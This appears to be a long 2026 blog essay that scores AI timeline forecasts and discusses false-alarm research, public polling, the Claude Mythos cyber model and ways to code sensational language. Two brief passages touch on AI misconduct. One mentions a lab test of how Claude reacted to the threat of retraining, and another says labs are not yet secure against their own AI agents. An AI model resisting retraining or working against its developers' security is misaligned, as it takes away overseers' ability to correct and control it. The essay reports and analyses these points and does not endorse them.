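*situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by an independent blogger, grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The blogger did much of the research with Claude and runs a website that updates the grades.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts were most accurate on computing. An audit by Nathan Delisle in June 2025 found his growth rates "roughly supported," although individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Spending on chips and data centers exceeded his projections.

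He also predicted that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, and this came true for work with clear instructions. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 83 percent on GDPval, a test built from real professional tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 80 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard programming test.

Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher, which includes deciding what to test. His AGI prediction is still unresolved, with a year to go.

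He sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. That forecast probably failed, though it may have missed narrowly. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. The AI Futures Project puts the leading company's growth at five- to sevenfold a year, and at sixfold, $60 billion in late March would become about $94 billion by the end of June.

Aschenbrenner's clear failure was his forecast that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the leaders, at a fraction of the price. The blogger argues that this weakens the case for an arms race, because restricting access to a model gives little advantage if a near-equal is free to download a few months later. A commenter replied that open models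 were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the leaders' advantage. The blogger had already said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

Aschenbrenner's security forecast is nearly impossible to grade. He warned that American labs would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. No such theft has become public, but a successful one could have stayed secret. Chinese developers could also copy American models without spying, by training their own models on the American models' answers. The government AGI project he expected by 2027 or 2028 hasn't appeared, though national security agencies have become more involved in AI.

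### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In 2025, a computational physicist examined the code and published a critique almost as long as the model's documentation.

The critique dealt at length with a method based on METR's "time horizon." An AI system's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate, here 80 percent. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

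That small-looking assumption has a strange consequence. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The first ten doublings take about 29 months, the next ten take about 10, and all the rest together take less than 6. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, so it isn't drawing much on the evidence.

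The forecasters had some reason to expect the curve to bend upward. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upward at some point. But this doesn't establish when it bends, and it doesn't support the figure of 10 percent, which the forecasters used in their model as if it were known exactly.

The critic also found that one of the reasons given for expecting faster growth supported the opposite conclusion. The forecasters had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, because newer models reach the public record sooner. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. In June 2025 he released a revised model that met some of the objections, though he still disagreed with the critic about method.

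AI Futures Project later found an error in a graph it had shared. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the measured time horizon had grown at 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in the model's central path. Readers who relied on the graph would have thought AI was well behind the forecast when it was slightly ahead.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

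The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder," the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, after they found that coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Another update in mid-2026 moved the dates slightly earlier.

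That update introduced a simpler calculation, based on how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated the current multiple at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of about 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

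The result depends heavily on the current speedup, which nobody knows well. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. Anthropic's employees estimated a speedup of 4. The same arithmetic gives 33 months if the starting speedup is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time horizon and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased" toward its existing views. The team also announced that its dates now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes the forecast clearer but also harder to prove wrong, because the team could blame a missed date on regulation or on a company's decision to wait.

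### The dated steps of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario, AI 2027. In the scenario, an AI system scored 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. The scenario put the leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October, four months later than the company in the scenario.

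The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent, but seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent. The team, which was grading its own predictions, preferred the lower figure.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. By then it had dropped several older predictions, including the incorrect one about a programming score, so some of the rise may come from the shorter list. Its biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although the team suspects it picked a poor survey to measure this.

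The political forecasts were less accurate. *AI 2027* has China "wake up" in mid-2026 and bring its AI projects together under the state, which the team concedes doesn't seem to have happened. The team also expected the leading company to be secure against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. It now doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic meet that standard, because they aren't yet secure against their own AI agents. The scenario has China's best models trailing by six months, close to the gap of about seven months that the team measures. But it gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, and the actual lead was two months at most.

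### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All the dramatic events in *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 and speeds it up far more the following year.

The closest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz calls this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

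That is possible, but the two numbers measure different things. If the pace doubled and AI supplied just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.5. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take the conclusion partly on trust, although METR, an outside group, has seen the redacted evidence.

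In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the company's recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He didn't say that the process runs without people. The October report deserves more weight, because a company launching new models has a reason to make its progress sound exciting.

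The most startling number comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

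Much of the drop could reflect the delayed results of human research rather than the start of an explosion in which AI improves itself. A user of the forum LessWrong offers this explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The record also covers just 13 models from one company, tested on that company's own code.

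Two broader indexes of AI capability don't show the same jump, METR said in a note on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. METR's own tests do show rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but those abilities are also getting harder to measure.

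AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, by an amount close to the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. The much larger acceleration that the scenario describes for the following year is still a forecast.

### What Shumer saw and what he expects

Shumer reported that he could describe an app in a few sentences and have AI build all of it. Later evidence supports his account. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at the company in May 2026.

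He forecast that other office work would follow within one to five years, which means between February 2027 and February 2031. That period has not begun. The step from programming to other work is also the weakest part of his case. As Newsroom America explains, developers have made fast progress in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and the same training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. He also warned that the window for getting ahead would soon close, but gave no date.

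### Skeptics and sober forecasters

Confident skeptics have also been embarrassingly wrong. In early 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000," would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents didn't work and would need another decade. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) contrasts this with what he wrote two months later, after trying some new coding agents: "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." His forecast was wrong almost immediately for programming, though it could still prove right for agents that can do any office job. The 2024 critic of *Situational Awareness* who expected little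 from tool use and step-by-step reasoning made a similar mistake.

An early count is unfair to skeptics, however. If something happens in 2026, it confirms a forecast that it would happen by 2027 and refutes a forecast that it wouldn't happen for ten years. If it hasn't happened yet, neither forecast can be scored until its deadline. A tally in 2026 will therefore make the people who predicted rapid change look more accurate than they are.

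Some well-known older predictions of rapid change have missed their deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. There were none, but few of the people who had doubted him became famous for being right.

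Forecasts made by calmer methods haven't been very steady either. Sarma and colleagues report that between large surveys of AI researchers only a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. These shifts bring the researchers nearer to Aschenbrenner's view, but they don't show that he is right about 2027, since a whole profession can overreact to a year of impressive progress.

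The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. As a rough benchmark, people who follow AI closely are fully right about half the time when they predict only one year ahead.

### The scores in December 2026

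In the table, "pending" means that the deadline hasn't passed, and "too vague" includes claims that outsiders have no way to check.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Computing power and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year | Met so far |
| Aschenbrenner | Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Met, for clearly defined work |
| Aschenbrenner | AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Probably missed |
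| Aschenbrenner | Open-source models fade | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner | American labs leak key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | Too vague |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027, and a US government project by 2027 or 2028 | Pending |
| *AI 2027* | 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027* | $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company by late 2025 | Met |
| *AI 2027* | China unites its AI projects in mid-2026 | Missed |
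| *AI 2027* | The leading company is secure against criminals and insiders by mid-2026 | Missed |
| *AI 2027* | Software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and a superhuman coder in early 2027 | Pending |
| Shumer | Other office work follows programming within one to five years | Pending |
| Shumer | The window for getting ahead will soon close | Too vague |
| LeCun | Text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | Missed |
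| Karpathy | Agents need another decade, applied to programming | Missed |

The table includes eight settled forecasts from Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*. Three came true, counting the revenue forecast as a miss. If those eight were a random sample, the true success rate could be from about 9 to 76 percent. The State of AI Report gets half of its forecasts right, which is well inside that range. Telling a success rate of 40 percent from one of 50 percent would take nearly 400 settled forecasts of each kind. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

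The eight forecasts in the table aren't a random sample. The most concrete forecasts are the easiest to grade, and the largest claims, about superintelligence and takeover, are left out because nobody can grade them yet. Splitting "models outpace college graduates" into five tests would also change the total, and one unusually fast or slow year for AI would shift several results in the same direction.

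Even this small sample shows that dramatic texts are not always wrong. Aschenbrenner's forecasts of computing power and AI ability sounded wild to many people in 2024, and they have held up well. Several of the failed forecasts concern China and secrecy, which are among the most dramatic parts of the two texts. The writers may have let a good story replace evidence there. But the Chinese government's decisions, unlike growth in computing power, don't follow a trend that anyone can extend, so forecasts about them would probably have been less accurate in any style.

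## Surveys and false-alarm studies: do repeated warnings cost trust?

Several dramatic AI forecasts have already missed their dates, and others will come due over the next few years. Some commentators expect the public to stop listening, as the villagers did in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates already had this problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. The most relevant experiments concern false alarms about the weather, and opinion polls offer some indirect evidence about AI.

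### False alarms about ice and tornadoes

In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation siren sounded so often by mistake that people began to doubt it. One resident told Nautilus that if it went off now, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she thought that was probably the wrong decision.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found a milder version of this reaction in the laboratory. They had 354 students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the students could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent, so even the best possible advice would often be a false alarm. A computer advised most of the students, and some of them also saw the probability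 of freezing. The table gives their trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Computer advised salt when the chance of freezing was at least | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Freezing nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
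| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students trusted the most cautious computer least, about a third of a standard deviation less than the one that used the best threshold, although its false-alarm rate was only four points higher. They may have been reacting to advice that hardly ever changed, since its advice was to salt on 56 of the 60 nights. They also had good reason to ignore this advice, because salting wasn't worth the money on some of those nights. Students still trusted the least cautious computer, but it missed most of the freezing nights.

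Giving the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students whose computer used the best threshold, adding the probability cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. Raising the threshold to 30 percent cut that cost only to $1,033, a difference that could be due to chance. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. More than half of every computer's warnings were false alarms, so the results don't show how people treat a source whose warnings usually prove right.

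Studies of real tornadoes disagree. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. A false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher went with about 18 percent lower odds of taking action.

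Other researchers found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found that the perceived ratio had no significant effect on protective action among 419 people in Japan who had received a heavy rain warning in 2023.

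It is also unclear how false alarms could put people off if people don't notice them. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, about 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual rate was above 50 percent in most of those areas. Places with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier there. False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings a little, but the evidence doesn't suggest that a few will make everyone stop listening.

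### How a missed AI forecast is different

People in the path of a tornado warning soon learn whether the tornado came. They also hear many warnings from the same agency, about a quarter of which prove right. Many readers will have forgotten a forecast of AI takeover by the time its date passes, which should weaken the cry-wolf effect. But no AI takeover has happened to show that such a warning can be right, so each failed forecast may reduce trust more than a false tornado warning does.

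Readers may also blame a failed forecast on people who never made it. Unlike a weather service, which has a single record, AI forecasters make conflicting predictions and share a reputation. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI smarter than people would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years. Critics soon accused him of crying wolf, though nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

Heeding the warning can also mean giving up far more. A family that shelters from a tornado loses part of an evening, but a country that halted AI development could lose new medicines and economic growth. As in the students' road-salting problem, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the possible loss is human extinction, even an expensive precaution may be worth taking against an unlikely danger, so an official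 could reasonably act on a warning that is probably a false alarm.

### Did earlier technologies bring similar warnings?

At the same conference, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. A writer worried about AI checked this history in an early 2025 essay.

Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after one killed a telegraph lineman in public in 1889. But the writer found nobody who had expected either technology to end the world. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, did raise that fear, and a 2008 lawsuit claimed that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe, whereas some of the leading experts on AI are themselves warning of the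 danger.

The Y2K computer bug is a harder case because experts did take it seriously. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these programs would fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent years repairing them, and little went wrong. Successful warnings can look like false alarms, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real, even though the repairs were one reason so little went wrong.

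The writer's examples refute Guo's claim about trains and electricity, but they cover only a handful of technologies. Rode and Fischbeck collected forecasts of climate catastrophe, many by scientists, and most of the predicted dates have passed without the catastrophe happening. Expert concern makes AI different from trains, but it doesn't show that the experts are right.

The essay also considered a narrower charge, that safety advocates had predicted disasters from particular AI models that proved harmless. The writer asked on Twitter for examples and received no specific prediction that had failed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the writer's views, so this is a weak test.

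Several people replied with proposals for regulation instead. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models that it thought could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. Developers had already exceeded the minimum size for this class without disaster. The writer answered that wanting rules for a possible danger is different from predicting that it will happen. This is correct, but an official asked to restrict a model that later proves harmless may still remember the request as a false alarm.

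A reader raised a more damaging example in the comments. Researchers had tested in the laboratory how Claude would react to the threat of retraining. A popular X account presented the result as a sign that everyone might soon be dead, without mentioning that the researchers had set up the situation. The post didn't predict anything by a specific date, but someone who learns what it left out has more reason to distrust the account than if it had made a dated prediction that failed.

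The writer concluded that safety advocates as a whole had not cried wolf, but conceded that the charge would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years.

### What Americans told pollsters

Concern about AI has grown among US adults since 2021, but it should have fallen if people were tuning out warnings about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

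These figures don't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Someone who has stopped believing in a machine takeover may have started worrying about jobs instead, and so given Pew the same answer as before.

Pew's figures also give little support to the opposite complaint, made by some people in the industry, that warnings have been too effective and have turned the public against AI. In August 2024, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share was the same in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 people described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *AI 2027* appeared between the two surveys, and Shumer's post spread only a week or so before the second. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent, according to Pew Research Center's full table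 of answers.

Other polls from 2026 also found that the public was wary of AI. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people were highly concerned about specific harms and disliked AI companies, but that many regularly used AI, even for questions about health and household budgets.

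Opinion of AI can also improve soon after a wave of alarm. In September 2026, a junior Anthropic employee warned that AI could end humanity, and the warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found opinion of AI to be 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. The warning may have had no lasting effect, or the September poll may have caught a brief drop. If each poll had about 1,000 participants, the four-point rise in favorable opinion could also be mostly chance.

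### Why a fall in approval doesn't show that warnings caused it

The only large change in Pew's record came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and in 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Millions of people were also using a chatbot for the first time, reading about cheating in schools and wondering about their jobs. A national poll can't separate the effects of these events on public opinion.

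Later sources of hostility to AI have little to do with forecasts. More than 60 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to an Annenberg poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Opponents blame the centers for high electricity bills and heavy water use. Many people also remember that social media turned out badly.

The same article describes a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than two-thirds didn't trust Dario Amodei or Sam Altman to expand AI responsibly, and the same was true of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei is known for his warnings, while Zuckerberg had just published a manifesto promising a future that puts "power in people's hands." If warnings were the main cause of distrust, the more optimistic executives should have been trusted much more.

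Even a fall in approval right after a warning could have another cause, such as an accident that prompted the warning. A better study would survey the same people repeatedly and compare those who saw a particular warning with similar people who didn't.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Because of the danger, it gave access only to selected organizations, mainly large technology companies, through its Project Glasswing program, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. They were to use the model to secure important software before attackers had anything similar.

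Most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do, and secrecy can make a claim seem more impressive or more suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because nobody else could evaluate the model. Marcus adds that AI doesn't have to be AGI to do harm.

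Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Amodei had just repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis," so Altman may have been referring to more than hacking. Altman has given bleak warnings about AI too.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up in a field where models were already improving rapidly. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and treated the two skills separately.

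Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well models can work out how to use a known weakness in an attack. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some skeptics who had said the two models were about equal were often relying on results from an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy for both models that a difference was hard to see.

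The evidence on Mythos's ability to find weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor weakness and reported four false positives. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages are fewer false positives and better judgment of which weaknesses matter.

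The evidence therefore supported Anthropic's warning well on exploiting weaknesses and less well on finding them. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype." This doesn't settle why Anthropic announced them as it did. By holding back the model, the company lost sales but also signaled to every large customer that it had something powerful. Either an honest or a cynical company might have done this, so the restriction is weak evidence of motive.

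The lack of a major cyberattack afterwards doesn't make the warning a false alarm either, since the restriction was meant to prevent one. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours released an explainer video about Mythos a few days after the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he responded to criticism that he had been too alarmist and put himself at "50/50" on the title question. Such openness may help a forecaster keep an audience. According to a briefing on false alarms by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), transparency can reduce skepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source.

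### "Doom trolling" and Amodei's reply

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to companies warning about their own products at all, which he calls "doom trolling." He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published *When AI builds itself*, which discusses AI improving itself beyond human control. He argues that companies should stop building AI and try to make everyone else stop if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

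Newport leaves out a third possibility. A company may believe, as Amodei has argued, that the danger is real and that stopping alone would leave the technology to less careful rivals. The excuse sounds absurd from Ford because fixing its trucks makes its customers safe whatever other carmakers do, whereas a rival's uncontrollable AI could harm everyone. The argument is suspiciously convenient, since any company can call its rivals careless, but a company can believe it sincerely.

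Companies can also believe in a danger and keep going for the money. One of Newport's readers gave the example of fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew the risks of their business. Another replied that those companies hid the danger, while AI companies publicize it. Even so, continuing to build AI doesn't prove that a company disbelieves its own warnings.

Amodei defended his warnings in a post on X in August 2026, after another critic, Baker, blamed him for turning the public against AI (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust." He said people had distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades, and that an advertisement promising to cure cancer would just seem deceptive to them. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that actually curing cancer would earn trust, and that until then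 honesty about risks is no worse for trust than avoiding the subject.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the CNBC poll fits it, since young Americans distrusted executives with very different messages. However, decades-old distrust can't by itself explain why concern about AI rose 14 points in a single year. ChatGPT may have given people a reason to apply that distrust to a new technology. Amodei's claim about honesty is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

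### Does talk of catastrophe sell AI?

Critics often say that warnings of extinction are advertisements, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine this claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* as part of the broader argument that such talk distracts from present harms. They ask whether investment rose, whether the warnings caused the rise, and whether more investment would draw attention away from present harms.

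Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the resulting rush to build AI made people more worried. They add that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks. Frightening the public would also be risky, because it invites regulation.

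These are good reasons to doubt the advertising theory, but they don't disprove it. Swoboda and colleagues relied on industry totals and news reports, which can't show why an investor chose one company over another. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in how people see such warnings.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that the theory holds for a single company. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, only a few companies may seem able to build it safely, which appeals to their investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 after years of warnings. But investors could also see its growing sales, and might have invested as much if Amodei had never mentioned catastrophe. Aschenbrenner more clearly raised money on a dramatic forecast, but his investors were betting that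 AI would become powerful and profitable, not that it would cause human extinction.

The companies' recent behavior also fits the theory poorly. Ma reports that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. If they thought frightening forecasts attracted investors, they had a reason to keep the warnings strong. But they may have changed their minds about jobs or worried more about customers and regulators, and job losses are a different subject from extinction. Researchers could test the theory directly by giving investors the same financial information about an AI company, adding a warning of catastrophe for half of them, and asking how much each would invest.

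## Ways to detect sensational framing and to judge the forecast beneath it

Readers can rarely find out why a company or a blogger issued a warning, but they can examine its wording. Researchers have developed ways to mark emotional and exaggerated language, first by hand and then by computer. Readers still have to judge how likely the forecast is, which is harder than finding such language.

### Marking a text by hand

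*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) defined 14 propaganda techniques for people to mark in news articles. Three resemble sensational framing. Loaded language is wording with strong emotional implications, good or bad. An appeal to fear builds support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. Exaggeration, which the paper groups with minimization, makes something seem larger, better or worse than it is.

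Six professional coders worked through 536 articles. Two coders read each article separately, marked the passages and named the techniques, then met with a third person to settle their differences. They ended up with 8,981 passages.

Coders can disagree about where a passage begins and ends and about how to label it. In Aschenbrenner's line "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," one coder might mark the whole sentence as an appeal to fear, while another marks only "torch of liberty" as loaded language. Both have noticed the same rhetoric, but a simple count would record a disagreement.

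Researchers also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders each call 20 of 100 sentences fearful. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 sentences, mostly ones that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. If the coders agree on 84 sentences, their kappa is 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100. For passages of varying length, many researchers use gamma, which also corrects for chance but gives partial credit when passages overlap, as *ConspirED* (2025) explains.

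Trained coders often disagree when they mark propaganda. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a trial where four coders marked six articles separately. Their agreement score (gamma) was 0.34 for the passages alone and 0.31 when the labels also had to match. After coders discussed the disputed cases, scores rose as high as 0.76. But the later scores compare each coder's work with a final version that the coder had helped to write, so some of the increase came from the method of comparison.

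Agreement also depends on what coders have to judge. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compares two schemes for coding propaganda tweets. Coders using the scheme about the writer's intent reached a kappa of only 0.31, because several intentions often seemed plausible at once. They reached 0.59 with the other scheme. Anyone coding AI forecasts would probably do better to ask what the words do than whether the author was trying to raise money.

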